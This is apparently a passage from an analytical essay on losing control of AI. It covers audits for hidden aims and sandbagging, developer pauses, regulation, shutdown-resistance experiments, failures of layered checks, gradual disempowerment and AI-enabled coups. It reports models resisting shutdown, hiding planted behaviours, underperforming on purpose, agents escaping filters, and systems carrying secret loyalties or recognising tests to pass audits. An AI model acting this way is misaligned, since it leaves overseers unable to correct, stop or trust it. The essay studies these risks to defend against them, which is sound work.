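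A sudden takeover by one system would leave people very little time to complete the four steps, so the earlier decision to build or connect the system would matter more. Many copies acting over months would give people more time and more mistakes to notice, but a shutdown would have to reach nearly all of them. In a gradual loss of control, there may be no alarm because someone has approved each change.

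### Searching for hidden aims

A hidden aim is the hardest problem to detect, because the system acts to conceal it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested whether people could find one. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic scoring systems used in training would reward, including exploiting their errors, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

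Three of the four teams found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This is encouraging for a developer's own auditors, who can have that access, but less so for customers and outside researchers, who usually can't. All four teams also knew that they were looking for something unusual, and auditors of a new model would not know this.

Later experiments have tested AI systems as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its automated auditors found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. For *AuditBench*, a harder and much larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

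The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of the investigations. The best additional tool used a second model to write many varied prompts for the auditor to try, which raised this to 58 per cent. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a developer given ten guesses about a real model would still have to find out which of them, if any, was correct.

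The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, the auditor succeeded in more than 80 per cent of investigations with the best tool. The gain from that tool largely disappeared when a model had learned from demonstrations and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. An auditor therefore does worst when a model hides its behaviour well, which is the case that matters most. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable auditor might do better.

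The auditor's findings also depended on its tools. Using only chat, it detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations and a habit of deferring to users in 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the model, it detected the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41. Using both methods should find more than repeating either one.

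An audit must also clear models that are hiding nothing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming in tests of their abilities. At first the team classified only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three innocent ones. With more powerful methods, it classified two correctly. The researchers who built the models had given some of the innocent ones odd habits to mislead the team, so ordinary models might cause fewer false alarms. The team was better at getting the underperforming models to show their full ability than at identifying them.

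False alarms are a serious problem when hidden aims are rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden aim, and an audit catches 90 per cent of these but flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 9 models with a hidden aim and 99 without. Only about 8 per cent of its warnings would be correct, and managers who had seen a dozen false warnings might stop taking them seriously.

Less careful systems are much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal the sabotage. The result is a reason to expect that Anthropic would catch a clumsy saboteur, but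 five models are too few to estimate reliably how often.

### Finding the source and the cause

Once people have noticed harm, they need to know which system caused it and who controls that system. A bank that sees thousands of suspicious payments may not be able to tell whether they come from an AI system, a criminal gang or a fault in its own software. If many companies run the same published model, investigators could prove which model was responsible and still not know which computer to switch off.

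In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find that governments and developers lack a common framework for analysing such incidents. They recommend that governments improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources. Records of who operates large clusters would help investigators find a system that needs a data centre, but would be less useful for finding small models on ordinary computers.

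People also need to know why the system misbehaved, because the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. If a faulty reward caused the problem, changing the reward may solve it. If the system has a hidden aim, punishing the visible misconduct may only make the aim harder to find. *AuditBench* provides some evidence of this. Training models not to confess made them much less likely to admit to their behaviours, but all of them still showed those behaviours more often than the original model did.

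### Deciding to stop

No leading developer would pause in 2023, but that had changed by 2026. Axios reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

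In September, OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, the company did this after stopping a training run in which an agent had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

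Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes make real sacrifices to deal with a safety problem, but weaker evidence that they would stop in time. The pauses came after agents had broken out of their test environments, and the companies themselves chose what to pause and for how long. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most reassuring case because OpenAI shelved the model before release, based on internal tests.

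Competition could also make a company less willing to stop next time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's pauses that summer show that a company can stop some work without having promised to. But a pledge is most useful when stopping is expensive and rivals are close, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge for that situation.

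A company may also decline to pause a system because it would bear only part of the harm. Suppose a pause costs $50 million and a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being real. The pause is worthwhile for society if it would prevent more than $5 billion of harm. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the pause is worthwhile for the company only if it would prevent more than $50 billion. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two thresholds is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to developers.

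### What governments can require

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand information from developers and evaluate models itself. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

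The Commission has substantial power over AI models as products, but that power is poorly suited to emergencies. An evaluation takes time, and withdrawing a model from the European market would not turn it off in an American data centre. It is also less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to a model used only inside the developer's company, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began.

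American states mostly rely on disclosure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal measures relevant to loss of control. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but it does not give officials the power to switch a model off. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

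Reporting rules help people outside the company learn what happened. The law's 15-day reporting deadline is much too long for an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. The limit is 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods begin only after the developer discovers the incident.

Governments would also need a clear threshold for when an incident counts as an emergency. Without one, officials might spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether to treat it as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold, and no consistent approach among developers to raising the alarm. They recommend agreed warning signs, protection for whistleblowers, regular exercises and containment measures that developers can use quickly.

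Some preparation for AI emergencies has begun. RAND has been running exercises in which participants play senior American officials at a National Security Council meeting and recommend a response to an AI crisis. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who had the authority to carry it out.

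Most of this work is still about preventing an incident or deciding how to respond to one. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little research addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control. He proposes two separate plans, one for containing the system and one for making infrastructure and institutions resilient enough to survive if containment fails. The second matters because a shutdown might only partly succeed.

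### Whether a model would resist

A model might resist an order to shut down. Palisade Research tested this in 2025 by giving 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warning them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

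Mueller attributes results like these to conflicting instructions, because the experimenters had told the models to finish a task and then announced an interruption. Most of the later evidence supports him. When the models were told to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3. In a Google DeepMind follow-up, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply.

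Grok 4 fits this explanation less well. It resisted shutdown in 72 per cent of trials despite the instruction to comply, and in 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the experimenters gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad notes that this is one model out of 13, in one kind of task, with nothing serious at stake. He concludes that the experiment gives little evidence of how a model would behave if its actions were leading to an existential catastrophe.

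That is a reasonable reading, but conflicting instructions would be common in a real emergency. An agent running a payments system may have orders to keep the system working at all times, and the person trying to stop the agent may have no time to word the request carefully. If even 2 per cent of copies failed to shut down, about 20 of 1,000 would still be running.

There is also a theoretical argument that capable agents would resist. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or interfere with it. Let g be the probability that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, and f the lower probability if the agent interferes. Let U be the value the agent expects if it keeps running, and P the value it expects if it shuts down. In the simplest case, the agent gains

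(g − f)(U − P)

by interfering. With g = 0.5, f = 0.1, U = 10 and P = 0, the gain is 4. Whenever the agent prefers to keep running, U is greater than P and interference pays. Thornley proves a more general version that does not require the agent to maximise expected value.

His proof assumes that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. An agent that assigns a penalty of 5 to interfering would leave the button alone in this example. Thorstad makes a related reply, that a request could change what an AI system prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things but prefers to drop them when he asks.

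This reply works best when someone has already asked for a shutdown. A system could obey every shutdown request and still prevent people from learning that they should make one. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem covers this case, because it requires agents both to obey shutdown requests and not to prevent them. He also argues that some proposed technical solutions would make models perform substantially worse, so developers need good evidence that models resist shutdown before adopting those solutions.

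A data centre operator can shut down a model without its cooperation by cutting the power to its computers. This is the strongest part of Schmidt's original argument, and it applies well to a large model in a known building. It becomes weaker as copies spread. If a system doubled the number of computers it occupied every three days, a nine-day delay would leave eight times as many to find.

A shutdown is also less disruptive when a replacement is ready. If people rely heavily on a system, switching it off can be so disruptive that nobody does it. A developer can reduce the disruption by keeping an older model available or by removing only the system's access to tools. People are more likely to act on an uncertain warning if they have a less drastic option than a full shutdown.

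### Combining several checks

No single check has to be perfect if there are several. Suppose a developer audits a model before release, uses software to read its reasoning, monitors its network traffic, has staff review its work and invites outside evaluators to test it. If each check misses a dangerous system 20 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000 (0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent).

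Now suppose that a single shared cause defeats all five checks in 5 per cent of cases, and that they are independent in the other 95 per cent. The probability that all five fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0503,

or about 5 per cent. The combined protection is now more than 150 times weaker, almost entirely because of the shared cause.

| Each check fails separately | A shared cause defeats all five | All five fail |
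|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | 0.032% |
| 20% | 5% | 5.03% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.001% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.03% |

Halving the failure rate of every check would barely change the chance of total failure, whereas reducing the probability of the shared cause from 5 to 1 per cent would make total failure about five times less likely. Adding a sixth check would help almost not at all if the same cause defeated it too.

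One plausible shared cause is a model that can recognise tests, since it could behave well in both the developer's audit and the outside evaluation. Another is incomplete records. The software that reads the model's reasoning and the staff who review its work may depend on the same log, and neither would see an action missing from it. A third is using the same AI model for several checks, as with the two managers' agents in the hospital example.

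Organisations can create shared causes of failure without any technical fault. If all five warnings go to one manager with a release date to meet, that manager can dismiss all five. Auditors who trained together and read the same research may also overlook the same problems. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own evaluations on the other's public models. Anthropic gave this kind of concern as a reason for the exchange, warning that limited exchange between developers allows blind spots to emerge.

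Exchanging tests makes the checks more independent, though not completely. Two companies that build similar models in similar ways may still share assumptions, and both may want to release their next model soon. An outside evaluator with its own staff, its own access to the records and no stake in the release date would be more independent than either.

An organisation can gradually lose the independence of its checks by giving more of the work to one AI system. A water company might use the same model to run its pumps, read the alarms, investigate faults and advise managers on whether a shutdown is necessary. The company would still have four checks on paper, but the managers might have nobody left who could tell them that the model was wrong.

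## Power that people hand over to AI systems

The managers of that water company would lose control even though nobody had attacked it or stolen a password. Most practical limits depend on an AI system lacking something, such as money, an account or a repair crew, so they stop working once people supply it.

When a shipping company puts an AI system in charge of its routes, purchasing and hiring, for example, it also gives the system the money, access and staff it needs. The main remaining limit on the system is the company's ability to take the work back, and the company can lose that ability over the years without anyone deciding to give it up.

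### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how handing power to AI systems could become an existential catastrophe. It gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures mostly produce things that people want. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labour, taxes and cooperation, so even a dictator has to look after the population to some extent. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on its people in this way.

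In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

People could gradually lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, with no hidden aims or sudden jump in ability. Auditors checking each system for hidden aims would then find nothing wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many systems contributing to it.

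### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on what people earn and spend, and $20 billion from company profits. If a tenth of the population stopped working and spending for a year in protest, the government would lose about $8 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue.

AI systems then take over most jobs. Revenue doubles to $200 billion, but only $20 billion comes from people. The same protest would now cost $2 billion, or 1 per cent of revenue. If the companies that run the AI systems threatened to move a tenth of their business abroad, the government would stand to lose $18 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why ministers might start to listen more to the companies than to the public.

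Spending on people would also become harder to justify on financial grounds. If a child's schooling costs $150,000 and adds $300,000 to the taxes the child later pays, a finance ministry has a reason to fund schools even if it doesn't care about children. If the extra tax falls to $50,000, funding for schools depends on the goodwill of ministers and voters.

Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated weapons and surveillance could remove this check and help a government break up protests before they grow. They also expect AI systems to draft and interpret more of the law, until citizens need an AI system to understand their own rights. Elections might continue while ministers rely on AI systems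 to tell them which laws to pass.

In the milder version of this future, people are richer and safer than before but have little influence. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. Even the milder version would be an existential catastrophe, as defined here, if people could never regain their influence, but it would be easy to mistake for success because growth, crime rates and public services might all improve.

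Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who once funded the government would depend on its payments, which the government could threaten to withhold.

The mechanism may be weaker than this. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Pensioners pay little tax on earnings and do not serve in the army, yet most rich countries treat them fairly generously, partly because they vote. Voting therefore gives people some protection even when the state needs little from them. But other people count pensioners' votes, staff the courts and would probably protest if a government cancelled an election. Norway also still relies on its citizens to be its soldiers and officials. Neither example shows how long voting rights would last in a state that needed nobody's help to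 run.

### Gradual damage and sudden collapse

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions may run smoothly while no longer serving people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes a different ending, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which people can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls this risk "accumulative" to distinguish it from the sudden, "decisive" kind.

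Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. For example, a country could probably survive a week without electronic payments if shops took cash and people trusted official announcements. If fraud had already destroyed that trust and most shops had stopped taking cash, the same outage might lead to panic buying and riots. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of size 100. Four harms that each reduce this by 15 leave it able to absorb only 40, so it could no longer survive a shock of 50.

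The two accounts call for different defences. Cash, spare equipment and trusted broadcasters would help against a collapse, but they would give people little influence over a government that ran efficiently without public involvement.

The claim in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that is hardest to support is that recovery would be impossible. Germany and Japan rebuilt within a few decades of 1945, though with much outside help. To be permanent, a collapse caused by AI would have to affect nearly every country or leave something in place that stopped people from rebuilding.

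### Why people might not take the power back

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connects the gradual handover of control to a sudden takeover. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, though the essay gives only its author's view. It argues that AI systems won't need to seize infrastructure because people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically". The most capable system is usually also the most useful, so people will connect it to businesses, hospitals and power grids. By the time a system is capable enough to threaten humanity, it will probably be running many of them.

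If that is right, a gradual handover could remove the obstacles that make a sudden takeover by one system implausible. The system would not have to build robots or buy processors in a few weeks, because people would have spent years doing it.

MIRI's essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI systems. One has a team that studies every recommended trade, while the other follows the recommendations without checking them. Once the AI systems reliably outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The essay concludes that cautious organisations will lose to reckless ones.

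Whether competition pushes firms to let AI systems act without review depends on how much mistakes cost those firms. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue within days, but the industry did not go back to human traders. If an unreviewed trade earns $100 on average and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a firm still makes money unless the average failure costs it more than $1 million. Competition therefore encourages firms to be cautious when failures are expensive for them, and reckless when other people bear the cost.

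The essay also argues that each improvement makes a system harder to remove. If a hospital's AI system raises the number of lives saved from 100 a week to 200, removing it means 100 more patients die each week. That is a strong reason to keep the system running, even when there is some evidence that it is dangerous. But the hospital might be able to switch to an earlier, better-understood model instead of going back to its old methods. If that model would save 180 lives a week, 20 more patients would die each week after the switch, rather than 100.

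A shutdown across many institutions would also need political agreement. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. The comparison with an emergency is weak, since a tribute prevents no harm. In the spring of 2020, many governments closed schools and large parts of their economies within weeks because of Covid-19. But they acted after people had begun to die in large numbers, and a warning about an AI system might come before anyone has died.

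### The case that adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential case against rapid change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through society. Impressive models appear at the first stage, but most economic effects come at the last, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

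Factory electrification is one of their precedents. Early adopters often replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose much more when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and skills. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan says that there is a big gap between AI models and products, and that evaluating a model does not show whether products are useful.

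Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes can hurt people. Prospect's account of their work cites hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which have taken much longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Regulators can also punish carelessness. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

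They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and much of human work to shift towards supervising AI. A company that wants dependable results has its own reasons to monitor its systems and restrict what they can do. In this view, the shipping company's directors would hand over tasks but still set the company's goals and check its results.

However, people could still hand over power gradually. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a gradual impact would not make AI a normal technology. Narayanan himself may expect people to delegate a great deal. According to one poster's paraphrase of an interview, in the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, he has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems. If the paraphrase is accurate, the executives' control would depend on whether they could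 still recognise a bad decision.

### How much people have handed over

Surveys from 2026 support the claim that adoption is slow in most of the economy. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Figures published in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok show that the share of American firms generally that use AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. All of these figures are self-reported.

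AI companies have handed much more of their work to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second.

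OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurement. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

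Independent studies report more modest results. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI had increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Testing, approval and deciding what to build may be limiting releases, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

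The share of code that an AI system writes is a poor measure of its power, because an engineer may have chosen the task and checked every line. The share of research that it leads is a better measure, though "leads" depends on how the company rates the work. These figures are still a reason for concern because AI companies build the systems that everyone else will later use. If researchers at a few laboratories stopped understanding how their next model worked, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would give people time to notice but would not restore the researchers' understanding.

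### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive. He objects that they describe feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs or status often organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike and won restrictions on studios' use of AI.

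He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly, and the Chinese state controls companies and public debate more tightly, so each might interrupt the process at a different point. He expects opposition to grow, but also imagines a bloc of companies, investors and employees whose income depends on AI and who would defend its expansion.

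The criticism is fair, and it means a steady decline into powerlessness is less likely. But the screenwriters won because the studios still needed them. A strike is much less threatening when an AI system can already do the strikers' work. As Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is small and it is hardest to persuade people to act.

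National differences might not last either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which limit AI to protect their citizens' influence could fall behind economically, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people have lost the most control. A country that kept its human institutions could still give others an example to follow and a source of trained staff.

### Leaders and insiders who want AI's help

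Some people might hand power to AI systems to gain more of it themselves. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to take control of a country. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. A leader with AI systems that could do their jobs would need far fewer people.

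One method is to give a system a secret loyalty, so that it works normally for its users but serves one person when called on. A senior engineer at an AI company might train this loyalty into a model that the army later buys. The army would then supply the weapons, computers and permissions, so nobody would have to steal them. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an auditor often missed what the models were hiding, and a real conspirator inside the company might also be able to influence the audit.

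A secret loyalty is a hidden aim that a person has given an AI system, so the risk does not depend on the disputed claim that AI systems seek power for themselves. The result might be a human dictatorship rather than rule by AI. It would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity as a whole permanently lost its power over the future. That is more plausible if automated police prevent revolts and the system keeps enforcing the dictator's wishes after the dictator dies.

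People disagree about whether a coup carried out by AI systems on someone's orders would make a takeover by AI more likely. If the systems still obeyed that person after seizing the country, that would be some evidence that developers can make AI follow instructions. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* replies that the plotter would have to trust the systems to carry out the seizure and could not easily use people to supervise them, which would give systems with their own aims an unusually good opportunity to take power themselves. This seems right, because the plotter has to disable the same checks that would protect the plotter from the AI.

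### Rival AI systems

Mueller objects that the existential-risk argument leaves out competition between AI systems. A system that tried to take over would face others with different owners and goals. Banks could use AI to detect its fraud, and security companies could use AI to find its copies. Rival systems would also need the same processors and electricity.

Competition restrains AI systems best when people can use one to check or replace another. The shipping company could ask a second developer's model to look for signs that the first was favouring particular suppliers, and could threaten to switch developers if it found any. This works only if the two models are different enough not to share the same faults. If ten companies sell assistants that run on the same underlying model, a customer who switches between them is still relying on the same AI system.

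Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, replies that a balance of power among AI systems would not protect people if the systems had aims different from people's and were willing to cooperate against them. The outcome would then depend on the AI systems' total number and resources compared with humanity's. He is right if both conditions hold, but the second is hard to meet. Systems with different aims would have to agree on how to share what they took, and each could gain by exposing the others.

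People could lose power even if AI systems never cooperated with one another. European states competed for territory in Africa in the late nineteenth century, and their rivalry hastened the conquest. Governments that fear one another might similarly give AI systems control of weapons because human officers react too slowly. The systems would restrain one another, but the people in each country would have little say in what happened.

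Rivalry between AI systems is a serious obstacle to a sudden takeover by one system, which would have to defeat the others as well as people. It gives less protection against many copies of one model, because the copies may share an aim. In a gradual loss of control, competition between companies and between governments may be the main reason they give AI systems more power than they would like to.

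### How to tell whether the transfer is reversible

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure how much influence people have lost, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would measure how much power people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A company that uses AI in every decision might still be able to stop within a day, while one that uses it for only 5 per cent of its work might have nobody left who could do that part.

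An institution can safely switch off an AI system if it can survive without the system for longer than it needs to restore human operation. Suppose a tax authority could borrow enough to cover six months without collecting taxes, but would need two years to train replacement staff. It could not safely switch the system off in an emergency, but it could replace the system gradually over two years if the system kept working properly and nobody blocked the change.

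The time needed to restore human operation grows as skilled people leave. If 7 per cent of experienced staff leave each year and the authority trains no replacements, half will be gone in just under ten years. Managers may not notice, because the AI system will be doing the work well.

Practical tests would be better evidence than an organisation's assurance that people are in charge.

| Test | Evidence that people can still take the work back | Evidence that they may not be able to |
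|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off for a week | Staff keep essential services running | Managers cancel the test because it would be too disruptive |
| Insert 100 known errors into its recommendations | Officials catch most of them | Officials approve nearly all of them |
| Move the work to another developer's system | The change takes weeks | Only the present system can interpret the records |
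| Have a court overturn one of its decisions | Staff change the outcome and similar cases | Staff cannot find out how to change it |

A low rate of human intervention is ambiguous on its own. If officials accept 99 per cent of a system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped reading them. Inserting known errors into the recommendations shows which explanation is right, as long as the officials don't know when to expect a test.

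People have reversed harmful automation before. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was much simpler than modern AI, used averaged income figures to claim that welfare recipients owed the government money. It ran at full scale from 2016. In November 2019 a federal court declared one of its debts unlawful, and the government later promised to refund about 470,000 debts. The reversal took more than three years, even though the judges, journalists and lawyers who challenged the system did not depend on it.

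A successful test at one institution is less reassuring if many others are automating at the same time. A single tax authority that needed to replace its AI system could hire accountants from private companies and recall recent retirees. If every tax authority, bank and accounting firm had stopped training people ten years earlier, they would all be competing for far fewer accountants.
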